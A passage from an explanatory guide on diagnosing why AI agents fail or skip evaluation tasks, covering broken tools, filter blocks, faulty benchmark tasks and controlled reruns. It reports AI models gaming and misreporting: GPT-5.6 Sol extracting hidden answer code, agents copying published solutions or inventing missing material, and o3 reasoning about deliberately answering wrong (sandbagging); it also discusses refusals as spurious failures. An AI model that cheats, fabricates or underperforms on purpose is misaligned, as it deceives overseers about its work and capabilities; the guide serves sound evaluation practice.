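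Tool outputs are better evidence about the environment than the agent's own statements, because the agent does not write them, but they still need interpreting. An error suggesting that a program is missing can also appear when the agent mistypes the name of a program that works. In a security exercise, a denied permission may be an obstacle that the designer intended the agent to overcome. Mohl and colleagues grade such findings from 0 to 3. A clear fault that does not appear to affect the validity of the test gets a 2, and one that changes whether agents pass gets a 3. A missing program that the agent quickly replaced with another would get a 2 at most.

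A broken tool can also lead to behaviour that looks like a refusal. *Beyond Function Calling* (2026) describes a test of agents with unreliable tools. In 48.6% of the failed runs, the agent kept using tools intensively after an error without recovering. In another 26.7%, it stopped early or returned an invalid answer. An evaluator who reads only the end of a transcript could mistake an early stop for a refusal.

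Suppose an agent has to list the open ports on a server. It calls nmap and gets "command not found", then tries to install it and gets a timeout. Twelve messages after the nmap call, its last message says that it is an AI model and cannot access networks. On its own, that message looks like a self-disclaimer, and it is false as a general statement about the model, but the missing program probably led to it. The evaluator should therefore work backwards from the last message to the first thing that went wrong.

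Requests for help can also be hard to classify. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) tests whether agents know when to ask for help, and its analysis of more than 3,600 failed runs includes agents that invented material to fill gaps in their information. Asking for a missing password is better behavior than that, but in UK AISI's case study, an agent that asked could only get the scaffold's instruction to carry on.

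The table combines signals from the guide and the case study with the causes of non-attempts in ordinary question-and-answer tests.

| What the transcript contains | Likely cause | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| An apology in the first message, before any tool call | Trained refusal | A separate filter inserted the message, or alarming words in the evaluator's instructions triggered the refusal. |
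| The same apology hundreds of times | Trained refusal, which the scaffold prolonged by asking the model to continue | The model refused once and then copied its own earlier messages. |
| An empty reply with a policy notice or a filter code | Filter block | The evaluator's prompt, not the task, triggered the filter. |
| An empty reply with no code | Technical fault | The model used up its output limit on reasoning, or the software failed to record a filter block. |
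| "Command not found", after which the agent stops | Missing tool | The agent mistyped the command, or the designer left the program out on purpose. |
| A statement that a file does not exist | Fault in the test's set-up | The agent looked in the wrong folder or never looked. |
| A claim that the model cannot run code, although the command line works | False self-disclaimer | The scaffold did not tell the model about the tool. |
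| A question to the user, with no further work | Missing information | The model learned the habit from conversations, or the instructions did not say that nobody would answer. |
| Many different approaches, then a long summary and no more tool calls | The agent ran out of ideas | The task is impossible as set, or the long transcript made the model less coherent. |
| The same failed command until the tokens run out | Poor recovery from errors | The tool was broken and no command would have worked. |
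| Almost no reasoning, although the evaluator set it to high | The setting did not take effect | The model itself decides how much to reason. |

The last row also comes from the case study, where developer A's reasoning models used few reasoning tokens despite a high setting. An agent can attempt every task and still perform below its ability because of how the evaluator ran it.

Some rows are stronger evidence of a cause than others. A filter code comes directly from the system that blocked the request, but a long farewell message could have several causes. When a transcript fits more than one explanation, the evaluator can remove the suspected cause and rerun the task.

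### Discarding a run or counting it as a failure

Once evaluators know why a run failed, they have to decide whether to score it. *From Evidence to Action* (2026), a study of how tool-using agents fail, counts a run as a failure if the agent makes an invalid tool call or wastes its budget. If the infrastructure fails, the researchers retry a limited number of times, then leave the run unscored rather than count it as a refusal. They also report the share of planned runs that they scored. In the full set of additional experiments, this was 2,062 of 2,073 (99.47%), so the 11 missing runs could hardly have changed the overall result.

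Discarding runs can matter far more when a model's own behaviour determines which ones drop out. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that tests how well AI agents handle long tasks, faced this problem when estimating the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Counting cheating as failure, which is METR's standard rule, gave an estimate of about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Discarding those attempts raised the estimate to about 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours), and counting them as successes raised it to more than 270 hours. Discarding the attempts also left no data for several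 informative long tasks, and only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's suite were eight hours or longer. METR does not consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement.

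## Testing the diagnosis by running the task again

A transcript can suggest why an agent did not attempt a task, but it seldom proves the reason. A model may write that it lacks a tool it has, or give a polite excuse for not doing a task it cannot do. The port-scanning agent that lacked the program nmap wrote that it could not access networks, but a model that had learned in training to avoid network scans could have written the same message.

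An evaluator can test the diagnosis by installing nmap, changing nothing else, and running the task again. Other suspected causes need different changes. If a model responds that it cannot see a chart, the evaluator can attach the chart or type out its numbers. If the model has a working command line but responds that it doesn't, the evaluator can state in the instructions that it does. If the refusal seems to come from training, the evaluator can reword the request without changing what the task requires.

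### Changing one thing at a time

The table gives invented results for four agents that failed to list a server's open ports. Each agent ran each version of the task ten times, and the numbers show how many runs succeeded. An agent can do this task without nmap by writing a short program.

| Version of the task | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
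| nmap installed | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Request reworded | 0 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Both changes | 8 | 8 | 6 | 0 |

Agent A lacked a tool. Agent B could already do the task without nmap and needed only a different wording, which points to trained behaviour. Agent C needed both the tool and the new wording, so an evaluator who tried each change separately would have wrongly concluded that it could not do the task. Agent D's failures are evidence of a capability limit, but only for this tool, wording and token budget. It might still succeed with a different scaffold or a worked example in the prompt.

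A single rerun proves little, because models vary from run to run. Suppose a model attempts a certain kind of task in 30% of runs, whatever the conditions. If the evaluator makes a change and reruns only the tasks the model skipped, the model will attempt about 30% of them even if the change had no effect. The evaluator therefore has to rerun the unchanged version as often as the changed one. If the model solves a task in eight of ten runs with the change and two of ten without it, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large only about 2% of the time.

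A successful rerun can also mislead, because a reworded request may contain a hint, or a new tool may give the model the answer instead of the means to work it out. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes agents with web access that found published solutions to security challenges, including the exact answers. Evaluators therefore have to read the transcripts of successful reruns as well as failed ones.

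If a model succeeds once the evaluator tells it that it has a certain tool, the evaluator can check the original instructions to see whether the scaffold failed to mention the tool or the model denied having it out of habit.

### Biology questions with and without tools

*LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) tested several leading models on more than 1,900 biology research tasks, with and without tools such as web search and code execution. Experts wrote most of the literature questions so that a model could answer each one only from a particular source. Without a search tool, a model would have to remember that source from its training, so declining to answer would often be reasonable.

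Tools helped a great deal with questions about research papers, patents and clinical trials. The best scores on Edison Scientific's *LABBench2* leaderboard are 85%, 91% and 93% respectively. Database questions remained among the hardest. GPT-5.2 got 7% of them right without tools, and the best score on the leaderboard is Gemini 3 Pro's 45%. To answer one, a model has to find the right record in a specialised scientific database, often among entries with similar names, and extract an exact value.

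The table gives the models' average scores across the benchmark, in per cent. The models date from late 2025 and early 2026, so the scores are not current.

| Model | Without tools | With tools and high reasoning effort | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 34.5 | 60.9 | 26.4 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 38.2 | 58.3 | 20.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.9 | 51.9 | 17.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 56.4 | 16.0 |
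| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.5 | 47.1 | 14.6 |

GPT-5.2 rises from fourth place to first. But the gains do not measure the effect of tools alone, because the runs with tools also used high effort. An evaluator could separate the two effects by also running each model with tools at ordinary effort and without tools at high effort. A smaller problem is that most of the averages without tools cover all 15 parts of the benchmark, while those with tools cover 14.

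The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes a cleaner test. Models answered the literature questions from LAB-Bench, the predecessor of LABBench2, first without any context and then with a search tool that held all the papers the questions referred to. Scores rose sharply with the tool. Because the collection always contained the right paper, the test shows how well a model can use a paper that is available to it. A model searching the open web might do worse.

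Reporting the attempt rate alongside accuracy makes such a comparison more informative. *EMBL AI Librarian* (2026) describes a system that retrieves life-science literature for a model. On LAB-Bench's questions about DNA and protein sequences, the system raised a model's attempt rate from 85.0% to 98.8% and its all-question accuracy from 52.5% to 63.8%. Attempted accuracy therefore rose only from about 62% to 65%, so most of the gain came from answering more questions. According to the paper, the model had been abstaining because it lacked evidence, which the system then supplied.

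That explanation is plausible but probably incomplete. If the model's earlier answers had stayed the same, it would have got about 82% of the newly attempted questions right, compared with 62% of those it had attempted before. Either the system also corrected some earlier answers, or the two sets of questions differed. They did differ somewhat, because the figures without the system come from the full benchmark and those with it come from the public part, about 80% of the total.

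On LAB-Bench's database questions, the same system lowered the accuracy of both models tested, by 2.3 and 1.3 points. Retrieved papers seldom contain the database entry needed to answer a question, so this result is weak evidence about whether the models could use a database if given access to one.

*BioMedArena* (2026) tested a fuller set of tools by running six Gemini and Claude models on LABBench2, both in a baseline set-up and with its own tools. Average scores on questions about databases, supplementary files and tables were between 10% and 25% in the baseline, and between 50% and 65% with the added tools. The averages with added tools are higher than 45%, the best score for database questions on Edison Scientific's leaderboard. An evaluator who had treated the models' failures with web search as a capability limit would have been wrong, or at least premature.

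The *BioMedArena* comparison changes a whole set of tools at once, so it does not show which tool mattered. Its tools also handled only text, and the models averaged only about 26% on questions about figures. The next test for those questions would be to supply the figure.

### Supplying the material directly

LABBench2 includes such a test. Laurent and colleagues wrote 101 questions about scientific figures and made three versions of each, in which the model gets the figure as an image, gets the whole paper as a PDF, or has to find the paper itself. GPT-5.2 has the highest leaderboard score on all three versions.

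| What the model gets | GPT-5.2's score | Correct answers out of 101 |
|---|---|---|
| The figure as an image | 66.3% | 67 |
| The whole paper | 64.4% | 65 |
| Only the question | 42.6% | 43 |

GPT-5.2 answered two fewer questions correctly when it had to find the figure within the paper, a difference that could easily be chance. It answered 22 fewer still when it also had to find the paper. It got 34 questions wrong even when given the image, and better search would not have helped with those. If a model responds that it could not locate a paper, an evaluator can use this design to test whether it would have answered correctly if given the paper.

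A model can also fail because of how it receives the material. In LABBench2, GPT-5.2 Pro scored too low on sequence questions that came with files, because OpenAI's interface did not accept the relevant file types for that model. Laurent and colleagues could recognise the problem because they had also run versions with the sequence typed into the prompt.

Giving a model tools does not help with questions it refuses to answer. Inspect Evals' *LABBench2* reports a rerun of parts of the benchmark with GPT-5.2 in June 2026. With tools available, the model correctly answered four of 14 questions (28.6%) about designing DNA cloning experiments. It declined about 40% of the questions, citing biosecurity. If that was six questions, it got half of the other eight right. To learn whether it could have answered the declined questions, an evaluator would have to reword them or use a version of the model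 trained not to refuse.

The rerun also shows how much scores vary without any deliberate change. Inspect Evals matched the original settings as closely as it could, but five of the six scores still changed. GPT-5.2's score fell from 56.4% to 52.5% on questions with figure images and rose from 41.6% to 44.7% on questions about laboratory protocols. If an evaluator had added a tool between two such runs, a change of three or four points would not have been evidence that the tool made a difference.

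### Medical questions with the images removed

An evaluator can also run the test in reverse, by taking away something the model had. In *JMed48k*, Xun, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran 20 models on 2,579 questions with images, first with the images and again without them. The questions came from Japanese licensing examinations for doctors, pharmacists, nurses and eight other health professions.

Without the images, GPT-5's all-question accuracy fell from 79.7% to 56.8%, and GPT-5 mini's from 72.3% to 49.2%. Both remained fairly high because the question text often describes the patient well enough to answer. GPT-5 declined 11.2% of the questions and GPT-5 mini 20.3%. For these, the models left the answer field empty and wrote that they could not answer because the figure was missing.

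The researchers had removed the figures themselves, so they knew this explanation was true, but they did not yet know whether the figures were needed to answer the questions. To find out, they sent the declined questions again and allowed the models to guess. GPT-5 got 25.0% right and GPT-5 mini 24.5%, compared with roughly 20% for random guessing. A model that had declined out of excessive caution would have done much better, so Xun and colleagues conclude that the models had declined because they did not know the answers.

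The printed percentages appear to be accuracies on all questions, although the researchers describe them as covering only the questions the models answered on the second try (250 of 260 for GPT-5 and 475 of 486 for GPT-5 mini). GPT-5's 25.0% matches 65 correct answers out of 260, and GPT-5 mini's 24.5% matches 119 out of 486, but no whole number of correct answers out of 250 or 475 gives those percentages. Accuracy on attempted questions would then be 26.0% for GPT-5 and 25.1% for GPT-5 mini. Both are a little better than chance, so the models probably had some idea of the answer to a few questions, but the conclusion stands.

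The paper's other figures imply that GPT-5 got about 70% of the same questions right with the images, and GPT-5 mini about 66%. The two comparisons are strong evidence about the cause, because the models could answer most of these questions with the images but could do little better than guess without them.

How the declined questions are scored also affects how much the images seem to help. The table gives the accuracy gain from having the images, in percentage points.

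| Treatment of the declined questions | GPT-5 | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Count as wrong | 22.9 | 23.1 |
| Left out | 17.0 | 12.2 |
| Replaced by the accuracy of the forced guesses | 20.1 | 18.1 |

If declined questions count as wrong, GPT-5 mini gains more from images than any other model. If they are left out or replaced with forced guesses, it gains less than Gemini 2.5 Pro, which gained 20.4 points and declined almost no questions. Using the forced guesses gives the fairest comparison, because most other models guessed when they could not see the image. Leaving the declined questions out understates GPT-5 mini's gain, because the image mattered for most of them.

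Models can still fail when given the missing input. Xun and colleagues also looked at 52 pharmacy questions whose answer options were drawings of chemical structures or reactions. With the drawings available, 19 models scored between 0% and 9.6%, below the roughly 17% expected from random guessing. The researchers take this as a sign that none of the models can read such drawings reliably.

The low scores could instead come from a fault in the test. Elsewhere in the paper, the six proprietary models average 75% on 126 questions with chemical or molecular images. If the 52 questions are among those, a model that scored below 10% on them could have scored at most about 63% on the full 126, even with every other question right. When every model does worse than chance, an evaluator should check the questions and the answer key before concluding anything about the models.

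### When the task itself is faulty

Changing a tool or the wording will not help an agent with a task that it cannot pass as written. Kirgis and colleagues looked for such tasks in τ-Bench Airline, a test of 50 customer-service tasks from the company Sierra. The agent talks to a simulated customer, looks up and changes bookings in a database, and has to follow a policy document.

The researchers examined results for 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. They first looked for tasks that agents almost never solved and on which the more capable agents did relatively worse. They then had two language models judge from the transcripts whether failed runs should have passed, and checked each task by hand.

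They found errors or ambiguities in 25 of the 50 tasks:

- In nine, the answer key conflicted with the policy, for example by expecting the agent to cancel a booking that the policy did not allow it to cancel. An agent that correctly refused would fail.
- In eight, the simulated customer's instructions were ambiguous.
- In eight, the database, a tool or the grading was wrong. In one of these, the tool for upgrading a seat changed only the price.

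The benchmark usually measures reliability, scoring an agent by its chance of solving a task five times out of five. An agent that solves a task 80% of the time has a 33% chance of solving it all five times. Averaged over the 13 models, this score was 20.8% on all 50 tasks and 40.0% on the 25 sound ones, so the average on the faulty tasks must have been under 2%.

Some of this increase comes from how the researchers searched, since discarding tasks that nearly everyone fails will always raise the average. The check by hand justifies discarding them, and it has some independent support from a team at Amazon, which had separately flagged 24 tasks, including 20 of the same ones. The language models flagged more tasks, 35 for GPT-5 and 33 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, so an evaluator who relied on only one of them would have discarded 9 to 12 tasks that the researchers considered sound.

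Kirgis and colleagues rescored the existing runs rather than repairing the faulty tasks and running them again. They describe the agents' capability as under-elicited by nearly half, which would be right if the agents were as reliable on the repaired tasks as on the sound ones. But the repaired tasks could be harder or easier. Without a rerun, the score on all 50 tasks could be anywhere from 20% to 70%.

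### Spurious and real failures

METR distinguishes between spurious failures, which a modest amount of extra work would remove, and real ones. A failure caused by a missing program is clearly spurious. Kirgis and colleagues cite a cybersecurity test on which researchers at Transluce raised performance by 10% just by installing missing Python packages. Refusals that disappear after rewording are also spurious, even though they come from the model rather than its environment.

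The distinction matters most for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails only because a package is missing, anyone who wanted to misuse the model could install the package, so the failure gives no protection. A failure that persists after a skilled team has spent weeks trying to fix it is more reassuring, although a better-resourced team might still succeed.

The evaluator should define "modest" before seeing the results, for example as two days of work on prompts and tools. Otherwise, they could easily keep improving the set-up for a favoured model and stop early for another. They should also make these improvements on separate practice tasks, because adjusting a prompt until the model solves the test tasks can inflate its score.

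Rerunning every failure can be expensive, so an evaluator may have to estimate from a sample how many were spurious. Suppose an agent solves 40 of 100 tasks. The evaluator reruns 20 of the 60 failures, chosen at random, and finds that 6 were spurious, which suggests that about 18 of the 60 were. If each of those 18 runs would have succeeded after the repair, the agent's score would be about 58% instead of 40%. With a sample this small, the number of spurious failures could plausibly be as low as 10 or as high as 28, so the corrected score could be anywhere from 50% to 68%.

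### Deliberate underperformance

All of these tests assume that the model is trying to succeed, but a model might do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Kirgis and colleagues cite a case from the evaluation organisation Apollo Research in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it would be penalised for doing too well on physics questions and should answer some incorrectly. They also mention a case in which o3 considered underperforming and then gave its honest answer, so such reasoning does not always lead to a lower score.

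A model that deliberately underperforms may decline a task or attempt it with a plausible mistake. Adding tools or rewording the request may then change nothing, because neither missing tools nor the wording caused the failure. In the table of four agents, such a model would look like Agent D.

An evaluator who suspects a particular motive can test for it by running the task again. Suppose the instructions mention that developers will restrict any model that scores above 50%. The evaluator can remove that sentence, keep the questions the same and compare the scores. A clear rise would suggest that the model had been holding back. If the score did not rise, that would be weaker evidence that the model had not been holding back, because it might have guessed the purpose of the test from the questions.

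On multiple-choice questions, a score well below chance is another possible sign, because a model has to recognise right answers to avoid them consistently. With 100 questions and five options each, random guessing gets about 20 right and almost never as few as 5. But this check would miss a model that aimed for 20, because its score would look like guessing. A very low score can also have other explanations, such as a misleading question or a faulty answer key, as the chemical drawings in the Japanese examinations show.

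Reruns give stronger evidence when the agent succeeds than when it fails. If an agent solves a task several times after one change, and its transcripts show that it did not look up the answer, it can do the task under those conditions. If it fails every time, it may lack the ability, the evaluator may have missed the change that would have helped, or the agent may have failed on purpose.
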